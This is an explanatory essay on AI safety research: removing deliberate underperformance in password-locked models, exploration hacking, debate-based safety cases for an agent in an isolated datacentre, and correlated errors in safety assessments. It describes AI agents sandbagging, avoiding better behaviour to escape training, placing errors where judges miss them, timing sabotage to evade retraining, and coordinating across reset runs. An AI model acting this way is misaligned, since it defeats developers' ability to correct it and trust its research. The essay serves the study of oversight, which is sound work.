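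Removing underperformance may be harder in ordinary models than in password-locked models, which researchers trained directly to do good work before adding a simple condition that hid it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the better behaviour may be less prominent in ordinary models, so bringing it out could take many more examples. They also consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate underperformance. An agent that has learned to produce convincing but careless reports may never have been separately trained to produce careful ones.

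The locks could also be fragile. On two of the four main tasks, training the locked model on the weak model's own poor answers slightly improved it, although those answers contained nothing better to imitate. To test a deeper kind of lock, the researchers trained models with only 18 million weights to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that had underperformed since the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover as those locked afterwards. The increase is modest, but the task was a toy one, and a habit developed over long reinforcement learning may be harder to change.

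The researchers also didn't test models that try to resist retraining, and none of their tasks resembled a research project that lasts for days. So the finding that one demonstration can be enough is best read as evidence of what is possible. The number of corrected projects a research company needs is still unknown.

A company would also find it hard to tell when training had succeeded. Greenblatt and colleagues could use the password to measure what a model was capable of, then check how much of that capability training had restored. A research company has no password, so if 5% of outputs are still poor after training, it can't easily tell whether the agents could do better or have reached their limit.

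Confirming an improvement takes far more labels than training might need. With the same error limits as in the earlier calculations, a perfect auditor would need about 180 audits to confirm that the share of degraded outputs had fallen from 10% to 5%. At 20 audits a month, that would take nine months, while a few good demonstrations might have produced the change in one update.

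## When training fails to bring out better work

The quick recoveries in the last section all began with good work that training could use. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model produces and someone grades. If the model never tries the better behaviour, training can't reward it, which is called an exploration failure.

### Good attempts that almost never reach an auditor

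Suppose one output in 1,000 includes an experiment designed to disprove the agent's own conclusion, and the company wants such experiments to become routine. If it audits 2% of outputs, the chance that an output includes one and is audited is 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000. At 1,000 outputs a month, auditors see their first case after 50 months on average. The wait has a 37% chance of being longer than that, and the company needs 115 months for a 90% chance of seeing at least one case.

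That one case would also have little effect on training. Auditors pass 86.5% of all outputs in the running example, so unless the auditor gives extra credit for the additional experiment, the report gets the same reward as most others.

But the agents do produce about one such report a month. If a language model searched all 1,000 reports for these experiments, an auditor could grade one of the reports that contain them in the first month. The search uses computing time instead of expert time, but it works only if the company already knows what to look for.

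Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse this trade between grades and computing. Their central quantity is coverage:

C = the largest value, over all tasks and outputs, of (chance that the best trained model gives the output) / (chance that the starting model gives it)

C is roughly the number of attempts the starting model needs to produce a good one by chance. If the goal of training is to raise the share of reports with a disproving experiment from 0.1% to 90%, and all such reports are treated as equivalent, C is 900. A simple method that grades whatever the model produces can need about C grades. Methods that seek out varied outputs can need only about d²/ε² grades, where d is the number of features that describe an output and ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward. But every method must still generate about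 C attempts, unless training penalises departures from the starting model so heavily that little improvement is possible.

This result helps a company with plenty of computing power and few auditors only in principle. Even with ten features and an ε of 0.1, d²/ε² is 10,000 grades, which would take more than 40 years of audits. The proofs also cover only a simple class of models, comparable to a network in which training adjusts just the last layer.

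### When every attempt fails

If no attempt succeeds, making better use of the grades doesn't help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model with 1.5 billion weights a map shaped like a star, with ten paths of ten points each leading out from the centre. The model had to find the path to a given endpoint but never did, so every attempt earned zero.

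Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected, but so did three methods designed for scarce rewards. Two of them score each step by how much it changes the chance of success. That chance was zero before and after every step, so the steps earned no reward either. When a more capable model estimated the chances instead, about half the steps received usable scores, but the trained model still failed and often ended up repeating characters. All four methods worked on a small star with three paths of three points, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

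Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed in an equal number of medium-sized stars, each with five paths of five points, and ordinary reinforcement learning solved the original task. Other easy stars didn't help. When the easy stars had only two paths, the model learned to check two paths and give up. When the paths were very short, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. A company that gives its agents easier projects therefore has to choose ones that require the missing skill. For example, a small project might teach an agent to test its conclusions if the first hypothesis is wrong, but not if the obvious answer is always right.

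Pass-or-fail grades make the problem worse because they treat a near miss like a complete failure. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a correct proof with a single typo, which gets the same grade as nonsense. Training can also make good attempts rarer. *EEPO* (2025) points out that a model that explores too little can settle early on a narrow set of solutions. An agent that passes with one style of experiment may stop trying others it used to try occasionally.

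### When nobody can supply a demonstration

A demonstration avoids all this by showing the model the better behaviour directly. A worked project takes 40 hours, a fiftieth of the 2,000 that auditors would spend during the 50-month wait. But Taylor and colleagues warn that good enough demonstrations may be impossible to produce for open-ended work such as research. They add that models trained to reason at length often develop their own style, and that imitating someone else's work could disrupt it.

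Training is harder when an agent can do better research than its auditors. An auditor may recognise an excellent experiment that she couldn't have demonstrated, but if the agent very rarely runs such experiments, she will hardly ever get to grade one.

The problem is harder when nobody knows what a good answer looks like, as with the question of whether good behaviour on today's honesty tests is any evidence of how far more capable models will behave. An expert could write a sample report, but it might contain the same mistake as the agent's, and her grades would be no more reliable than her report.

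Where people know a good habit but not the right result, they could ask the agent to follow the habit. For example, telling it to name and test the strongest objection to every conclusion might make a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 reports appear in most of them. Auditors could then grade how well the agent did this, and engineers could train it to do the same without the instruction. Where people can't judge the work at all, the only remaining option Taylor and colleagues see is to train on tasks that people can check and hope the improvement carries over.

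### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

A model could also deliberately avoid the better behaviour so that training never strengthens it, which is called exploration hacking. Its graded attempts might look the same as those of a model that never found the better behaviour. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't missing high rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. They list six possible kinds of evidence, the last of which uses debate, a training method in which two models argue over an answer.

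| Proposed evidence | What it might show |
| --- | --- |
| A second model that predicts the gains from further exploration | Whether strategies with high rewards probably remain untried |
| The best of many attempts by a trusted model | A minimum that the trained model should reach |
| Mathematical explanations of what happens inside the network | Whether training stopped at the best strategy or missed it |
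| Analysis of how the weights respond to small changes in the data | Whether some extra training data would raise the reward sharply |
| Experiments on models deliberately built to avoid exploring | Which training methods overcome the problem |
| Further training of one debater against a fixed opponent | Whether the opponent was already playing well, if its reward hardly falls |

The second proposal is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a trusted model produces a good experimental design in 5% of attempts. It then has a 92% chance of producing at least one in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95^50). If a more capable agent still produces good designs only 60% of the time after long training, it is missing rewards it could have earned. But someone has to pick out the good design, and grading 50 attempts at one task would take the auditors two and a half months. The method also gives only a lower bound on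 what the agent can do, so an agent that reaches 92% might be capable of far more.

Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap in their argument. They expect such a guarantee to require new techniques for examining a model's internals. They describe their view that deliberate avoidance is the main danger as "mostly a hunch", and they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck for more ordinary reasons. When the reward stops rising, training has settled on a strategy, but a much better one may exist.

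I think the idea is still useful, because it replaces a question about the model's motives with the question of whether the model could have earned much more reward. But the answer is only as useful as the grades. If auditors overlook untuned baselines, an agent that explores thoroughly will find more ways to get past the auditors.

### Improvement that stays within the audited work

Training can improve the work that auditors grade and leave the rest unchanged, even when audits are random. A kind of project that makes up 1% of the company's output gets one audit every five months on average, so its particular faults hardly affect training.

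*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 sets of test questions. Accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task in the training data and fell by 3.19 points on other kinds. One coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on other tasks.

Those models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, using identical settings but different problems. Each copy's training set had 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, code, or questions that require knowledge of fields such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with the knowledge questions. Training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics and code but didn't reliably help with other fields of knowledge.

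*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Training on open-ended chat, with a reward model as the grader, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Improving open-ended answers required a reward model, and the gains grew as the training questions became more open-ended. Grading by programs that check for a correct answer soon stopped helping, whichever questions were used in training. Both papers used small models, and neither covered projects that last for days. But their results are evidence against the cheapest plan for a research company, which is to train agents on tasks that a program can grade and expect their judgement in safety research to improve as well.

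The password-locked models in the last section often recovered across subjects, but Taylor and colleagues found that such recovery depends on how widely a model underperforms. One of their test models did badly on many tasks, and a single worked science question also raised its score on a set of computer security puzzles by 17 points. Another did badly only on the security puzzles, and examples from other tasks did not improve its score on them.

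To detect whether training has improved only the kinds of work it covers, a company has to keep some kinds out of training and audit them before and after. Suppose training covers the kinds that make up 60% of the company's projects, and cuts the share of degraded outputs there from 10% to 4%. If the rate in the other 40% stays at 10%, the true overall rate is 6.4%, but a company that audits only the covered kinds will report 4%. With the same error limits as in the earlier calculations, a perfect auditor would need about 120 audits of the uncovered kinds to tell whether their rate had also fallen to 4%, which would use the whole audit budget for six months.

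The old and new models should attempt the same projects, and the auditors shouldn't know which model produced which report. Otherwise, the effects of easier projects or better software could be mistaken for the effect of training. A stronger design, following Hu and colleagues, is to train one copy of the model on the first kind of work and another on the second, then test both copies on both kinds.

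### What a sharp gain can mean

If a few examples greatly improve an agent, that suggests it had been underperforming. Taylor and colleagues tested this inference in a game. One team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform, and another team had to identify which ones. When the second team could train the models, it fine-tuned each one on a single correct solution and looked for unusually large gains.

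Some ordinary models also improved. One with no hidden ability gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and so did an unaltered comparison model on a set of reasoning problems. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one example, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the winning game. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which favours lucky results. The team classified only two of the five models correctly.

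Even when a model really is underperforming, its gain can overstate how much it was holding back. One test model improved by 35 points on the security puzzles after a single example, but the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised its score by only 13 points. An auditor who took the 35-point gain as a measure of hidden ability would have overestimated that ability nearly threefold.

One control is to give the same training to a similar model that nobody suspects of underperforming. If that model gains just as much, the suspected model's gain is not evidence that it was underperforming. Another control is to let the suspected model try the same task many times before the training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines bringing out an ability as increasing the reliability of behaviour that the model could already reach.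 A few successes among thousands of attempts would show that the behaviour was within reach. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate how often a model will produce behaviour that never appears in a test, by extrapolating from the probabilities the model assigns to particular outputs. The method worked for specific harmful outputs, but it would be harder to apply to good research because a good experiment can be worded in many ways.

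### Learning curves and shuffled grades

The shape of the improvement provides further evidence. Donoway and colleagues measure how much usable information a model has absorbed from n training examples:

information absorbed = (sum of the losses on each example just before training on it) − n × (loss on new examples after training)

The loss here is the number of bits the model would need to encode the correct answer, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Suppose two models each start with a loss of 6 bits and end at 2 bits after four examples. The first already has the ability and needs one example to apply it, while the second has to learn it.

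| Examples | Existing ability: loss afterwards | Absorbed per example | New ability: loss afterwards | Absorbed per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two models start and end with the same scores, but the information absorbed per example falls for the first and rises for the second. Donoway and colleagues report the same contrast in arithmetic and reasoning experiments with several model families. When they taught a model a skill beforehand, a task that had looked like new learning began to look like the use of an existing ability, and the task took 10 to 100 times less information. They recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself, to exclude early gains in format. So far the method covers imitation of examples but not reinforcement learning.

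For reinforcement learning, engineers can train a second copy of the agent as a control, using the same outputs with the grades shuffled at random. Shuffled grades contain no information about quality, but training on uninformative rewards can still raise a model's scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Without the random-reward run, engineers would have credited the correct rewards with all 29.1 points, though they added only 7.7 to what random rewards achieved.

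Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test before, because when given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of the set, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on fresh problems, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training helps the model retrieve stored answers. Other explanations are the strength of the model and a detail of the training algorithm that amplifies existing tendencies.

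The response also depends on the model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of one model, saved at different points in its original training, responded differently to the same outputs and random rewards. The shuffled-grade control therefore has to use a copy of the agent in question, and the test projects have to be new. If the copy still improves, the gain came from something the agent already had, because shuffled grades carry no information about which work was better.

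### What it means when nothing improves

An agent that doesn't improve may lack the ability, receive grades too weak to guide it, or be resisting the training. A company can check the more ordinary explanations first.

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have auditors grade reports of known quality | Good and bad reports pass equally often | The grades are too weak |
| Count the good attempts among those graded | There are none | Exploration failure |
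| Replace the grades with a few demonstrations | Quick improvement | The ability was there, but the grades didn't bring it out |
| Add many more demonstrations | Slow, steady improvement | The agent is learning something new |
| Train a deliberately underperforming copy in the same way | The copy doesn't recover either | The training method doesn't work |
| Train a less capable model from the same family | It overtakes the agent | Inability is an unlikely explanation |

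Only the last result gives much reason to suspect resistance, and even then the agent's earlier training may have left it with habits that are hard to change. If good demonstrations don't help either, the agent may be incapable of the work or unable to imitate the way the expert does it.

Most of these checks need far more graded attempts than 20 audits a month can supply, so a company would have to run them on tasks that a program can score. An explanation that holds for those tasks may not hold for open-ended research.

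Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and they suggest prioritizing training that removes it whatever the cause. This makes sense when the training works, because a company can use the better experiments without knowing why the earlier ones were poor. When training fails, the company has to find the cause before it can decide whether to pay for better audits, more demonstrations or a different model.

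## A safety argument built on debate and continued training

The call for exploration guarantees comes from a larger argument about when a company could rely on research by an agent that knows more than its auditors. Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute made this argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025. It combines debate, a way of scoring work that people can't judge unaided, with retraining in a low-stakes setting. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

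### An agent in an isolated datacentre

The agent in the sketch is slightly better than people at AI research and might produce false results. Developers send it a question that would take a person roughly 5 to 15 days, such as which rule agent software should use for storing text it will need again. The agent works for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and may use the machines there as it likes. It returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre so that nothing the agent stored there carries over to the next question.

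The company in the running example audits 2% of its outputs. In the sketch, a debate between two AI debaters scores every action the agent takes, and developers retrain the agent on those scores at regular intervals. People couldn't read so many debates, so a model that imitates human judgement decides which debater won. This makes labels plentiful, but any systematic mistake in the imitation affects all of them.

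The paper gets a further check before anyone uses it. Developers train a version of the model to debate questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. They run the debate n times and use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 30% chance of passing one debate, and the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. But if the judge never recognises that kind of flaw, the paper will pass however many debates they run. Repetition also rejects more sound papers. If one debate wrongly rejects 5% of them, five independent debates reject 23%.

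### Debate as a training signal

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. One model gives an answer, another attacks it, and a judge who may know less than either picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and training makes both models better at winning. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, which would make arguing for true claims the best way to win.

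A critic can help auditors by making a hard-to-see error easy to check. Suppose an agent reports that a new method for detecting dishonest answers beats an older one. The critic objects that the older method ran on its default settings. The agent replies that it tuned both, the critic asks for the log of the tuning runs, and the judge only has to check whether that log exists. If critics helped auditors flag more of the hard-to-see errors without adding false flags, training on the auditors' labels could start to reduce those errors.

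In a recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, pick one, and split it again until the judge has only one small question to decide. They have to narrow the dispute this way because the whole argument may be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even an AI may be unable to write out a computation in steps small enough for people to judge.

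### Flaws that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes's *Debate update* (2020) describes a weakness of recursive debate known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. In experiments with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a debater multiplies two very large primes and claims that the result is itself prime. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't. But the debater can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to factor the number, and a widely used form of encryption relies on that being impractical. The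 critic therefore can't win, even though both sides know the argument is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and bets that its estimate is too high or too low. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true but rejects the overall claim, which requires all ten to be true. If the prover bets that an estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so its average gain is zero.

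This creates a difficulty for correct but delicate arguments, because an estimator can defeat them by doubting many subclaims a little. The protocol therefore needs arguments to be stable. An argument has a stability factor of s if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most s × ε. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this factor as ρ, which earlier stood for the largest loss from one decision.)

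If a conclusion depends on all 20 of its subclaims, s is 20, so a 5% doubt about each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two-thirds of them do. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority, so s is only 4, however many studies there are. When the available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects both true and false conclusions, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

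The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem. The earlier definition of stability used the probability of one subclaim given others, while the corrected one uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error more than a year after the sketch proposed building a safety case on this protocol.

Even the corrected theorem has demanding conditions. It guarantees correct answers on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions when both sides play almost as well as they can, so guaranteeing an error rate below 1% requires an ε of 0.2%. The prover must have a stable argument, and be able to answer every subclaim in it, on all but a fraction ε/s^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With ε = 0.2%, s = 4 and d = 3, the prover can fall short on only about 8 questions in a million. The proven limit on the estimator's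 computing also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. A real system might do well without meeting these conditions, but developers would need experiments to show that.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

Buhl and colleagues divide their argument into four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
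| The agent plays the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that realistic models can play well, signs that training has levelled off, and an exploration guarantee | Training settles on a poor strategy |
| Good play gives mostly correct answers | A proof about the protocol, and trials of human judges | Obfuscated arguments, or biases that judges share |
| Continued training holds the error rate down | Evidence that retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy of the model | The work changes faster than the model adapts |
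| The setting tolerates that error rate | An estimate of how many bad actions would cause harm, and a calculation that the agent can't take that many | Errors add up, or each one does more damage than expected |

### Whether models learn to debate well

The one direct test of training with prover-estimator debate went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators with 1 to 8 billion weights on questions about long passages. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate after training, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

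Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may fail to find honest play even when the game rewards it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise argues that research on supervising stronger AI should focus on learning. But Guan and Hou used small models and shallow debates, and they didn't measure obfuscation. Their models never learned to debate, so we can't tell from their results whether the protocol would protect a system that had.

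Simpler debates have worked better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. When a critic also commented on each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training with the judge alone.

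The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a company without correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training. But the method worked only when critiques had a length limit. Without one, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar problem, in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to attack everything so harshly that a weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

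Kenton and colleagues also instructed models to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the models reached about the same peak accuracy as models that weren't given it. This is mildly encouraging evidence that training can remove underperformance, though a bad instruction is probably much easier to overcome than a habit learned in earlier training.

Critics can also help without training, but not always. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs, each made up of a debater and a weaker judge, on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, a critic lowered the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often it rejected right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less of its own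 checking when it had a critique to read. Before relying on a critic, a company could therefore use problems with known answers to test whether it recognises wrong answers better than the company's auditors do.

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating many answers and critiques and selecting those that win. Adding a critic usually made answers more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques did not clearly improve accuracy further. The main test used only 28 questions, so it could have missed a modest gain.

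All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, but the sketch is meant for research questions whose answers can't be checked. The experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscation. Irving has written that experiments in the years after Barnes's report were too underpowered to detect the problem, so its absence from their results is not reassuring.

### Whether winning means being right

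When people can't judge a question, they can't check the agent's answer against the truth, so the sketch compares it with the answer from an imaginary complete debate. In this debate, the models would produce every possible argument and counterargument, and a human judge would decide every branch. The developers would have to show that the real debate gives nearly the same answer as the complete one, and that the complete one is usually right.

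Even a complete debate could go wrong. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project is unpromising without being able to defend that view step by step. A debater can also use a word in two senses, so that "honest" might mean "truthful" in one subclaim and "polite" in another. A judge who sees only one subclaim at a time would accept both, and prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this.

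The judges may also share a bias. Buhl and colleagues think getting good human judgements will be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, though good results in mathematics might not carry over to research. UK AISI, where they did this work, has asked researchers for a version of the protocol in which the estimator can block questions that exploit human biases. Developers would also have to show that the model imitating the judges doesn't misrepresent them.

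Continued training can't correct errors that judges miss. It applies the same pressure the agent faced before deployment, so it can stop the agent from drifting away from answers that win debates. But if new kinds of work contain more of these errors, the agent may keep winning while its true error rate rises. The regret bound includes a term for such errors, so it would then grow too.

### Counting the bad actions needed for harm

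The safety case also needs Z, the smallest number of bad actions that would add up to unacceptable harm. The sketch gives no values, so suppose a round in the datacentre has 1,000 actions, 1% of them are bad, and Z is 30. The agent would then take 10 bad actions per round on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one round is about one in five million.

This protection depends heavily on the error rate.

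| Error rate | Bad actions expected per round | Chance of at least 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 1 in 5 million |
| 2% | 20 | 2% |
| 3% | 30 | 53% |

The developers would therefore have to know the error rate accurately. A perfect auditor would need to check about 300 randomly chosen actions, and find no bad ones, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. Z is just as important. If a more capable agent needed only 15 bad actions, the chance of it taking that many in a round would be about 8% at an error rate of 1%. The sketch also doesn't specify what counts as one action, which affects every number in the calculation.

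If errors add up over ten rounds, the protection fails. The agent takes 10,000 actions, about 100 of them bad, and has a slightly better than even chance of reaching 30 bad actions after three rounds. To restore the original margin over ten rounds, the developers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.1%.

Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this by removing files, messages and half-finished changes that the agent could have used in a later round. But the developers keep the papers, so the effects of misleading results can still accumulate in their beliefs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that subtle sabotage over a long period could get around the reset, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they all use the same model. Ten runs of a model that favours one method may also all make errors in that method's favour, even without harmful intent.

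Errors within a round may not be independent either. Suppose one round in 20 involves a kind of experiment that the agent misunderstands, and it gets 20% of its actions wrong in those rounds and none in the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, but each of those rounds contains about 200 bad actions, so the chance that a round exceeds the limit of 30 is about 5% instead of one in five million.

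### Errors that an agent chooses

Buhl and colleagues worry most about an agent that deliberately makes errors where the judges can't recognise them. Because the researchers can't tell where the judges fail, they assume every remaining error does as much damage as possible. Z therefore has to be the number of bad actions a skilled saboteur would need. A saboteur could choose thirty bugs that all support the same false conclusion, whereas ordinary bugs might cancel out or affect nothing important.

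This assumption covers how much damage each error does but not when errors happen. An average error rate of 1% over ten rounds allows 100 bad actions. An agent could work perfectly for nine rounds and take all 100 in the tenth, more than three times the number needed for harm. Retraining would come too late if the debates revealed the errors only after the round, and wouldn't help if they missed them. A limit of 1% in every round would rule this out, because no round could contain more than 10 bad actions. But online training theory only limits the total loss over many decisions, which is a weaker guarantee.

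The repeated debates about the finished paper provide some protection, since a saboteur would have to get its errors past both the debates and the scoring of each action. The debates are less useful against a paper that misleads without stating anything false, for example by reporting three favourable comparisons and leaving out an unfavourable one. Scoring the actions behind the paper might expose the omission, but Buhl and colleagues say that errors that look harmless individually may require other methods.

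They also suggest that people may be less likely to miss severe errors, so the errors that remain would be inconsequential. However, an untuned baseline is easy to miss and can still lead a company to choose the wrong method.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before relying on it. The experiments with critics have since made one part of it more plausible by showing that debate can keep a weak judge useful during training on mathematics. Nobody has yet shown the same for the open-ended research that the agent in the datacentre would do.

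## When many small errors feed one large decision

A misleading research report may waste no more than a day of a company's work. But the company may also combine many such reports into one judgement, such as whether its next model is safe to release, and a wrong judgement could be catastrophic. The research is then no longer in the low-stakes setting. The company may discover the mistake only after the model has done harm, when retraining the agents that wrote the reports no longer helps.

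### From separate studies to one assessment

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which AI agents help make their own successors safe. Copies of the current agent work with human researchers on the next one, and the company combines their results into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new agent. That agent then helps write the assessment of its own successor, so one wrong assessment can make all the later ones unreliable.

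A company can't count on finding such a mistake by trial and error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Developers who want a model that makes money can test it with an imaginary trading account, then a real one, and learn from losses they can afford. In safety research, a direct test may cause the disaster the research is meant to prevent, so companies rely on indirect evidence.

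Bowkis and colleagues argue that this evidence can mislead even if every study's results and stated uncertainty are correct. They imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave, an error in that theory would undermine them all. A company that treated the papers as independent evidence would be far too confident.

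Errors can be correlated for several reasons. The agents may share weights, training data and a reward model whose biases they all learned. The human reviewers may share biases too, and the studies may use the same methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internals, but others are not.

Comparing studies two at a time can miss links between their errors. Suppose two studies err independently, each equally likely to lean too far towards "safe" or "dangerous", and a third leans towards "safe" exactly when the first two err in the same direction. Any two of the three look unrelated, yet all three lean towards "safe" a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent studies would.

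The links can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. Investors in mortgage securities had a similar problem before 2008, when they relied on correlations from years when house prices had mostly risen.

### What ten studies are worth

Suppose n equally informative studies each estimate how dangerous a model is, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors of any two studies have correlation r, the variance of the average of all n estimates is

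σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent studies would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that would be just as informative:

effective number of studies = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten studies with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 10 studies | Value of 100 studies | Limit for any number |
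| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Any number of studies is worth at most 1/r independent ones, where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, the limit is two. Even if agents can write a hundred studies as easily as ten, the extra ninety would add almost no information.

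Correlated errors can greatly affect a release decision. Suppose a company starts with a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and each study alone would double the odds that the model is safe. If the company treats ten studies as independent, it multiplies those odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and estimates the remaining risk at about 1 in 4,100. But if the studies' errors follow a normal curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the odds rise only by a factor of 2^1.8, or about 3.5. The remaining risk is then about 1 in 15 (6.6%), roughly 270 times the company's estimate.

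A shared assumption can limit what the studies show even if they are otherwise perfect. Suppose all ten rely on a test that has a 10% chance of not measuring honesty at all, in which case even a dangerous model would pass. If a safe model always passes, the risk that the model is dangerous after ten passes is at least (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 2.4%, and more studies with the same test can't bring it below that.

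### How alike AI systems' errors are

The measurements so far come from short questions with known answers, and they show high correlations between errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers was right. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from 5 to 40 copies didn't make the market more accurate, and the market never did better than one copy answering alone.

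In one family of models, training to favour preferred answers raised the correlation between errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion. If a company uses online training to teach all its agents from the same auditors' labels, their mistakes might likewise become more alike, even as they become rarer. However, the questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the correlations.

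Models from different developers also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes these figures harder to interpret.

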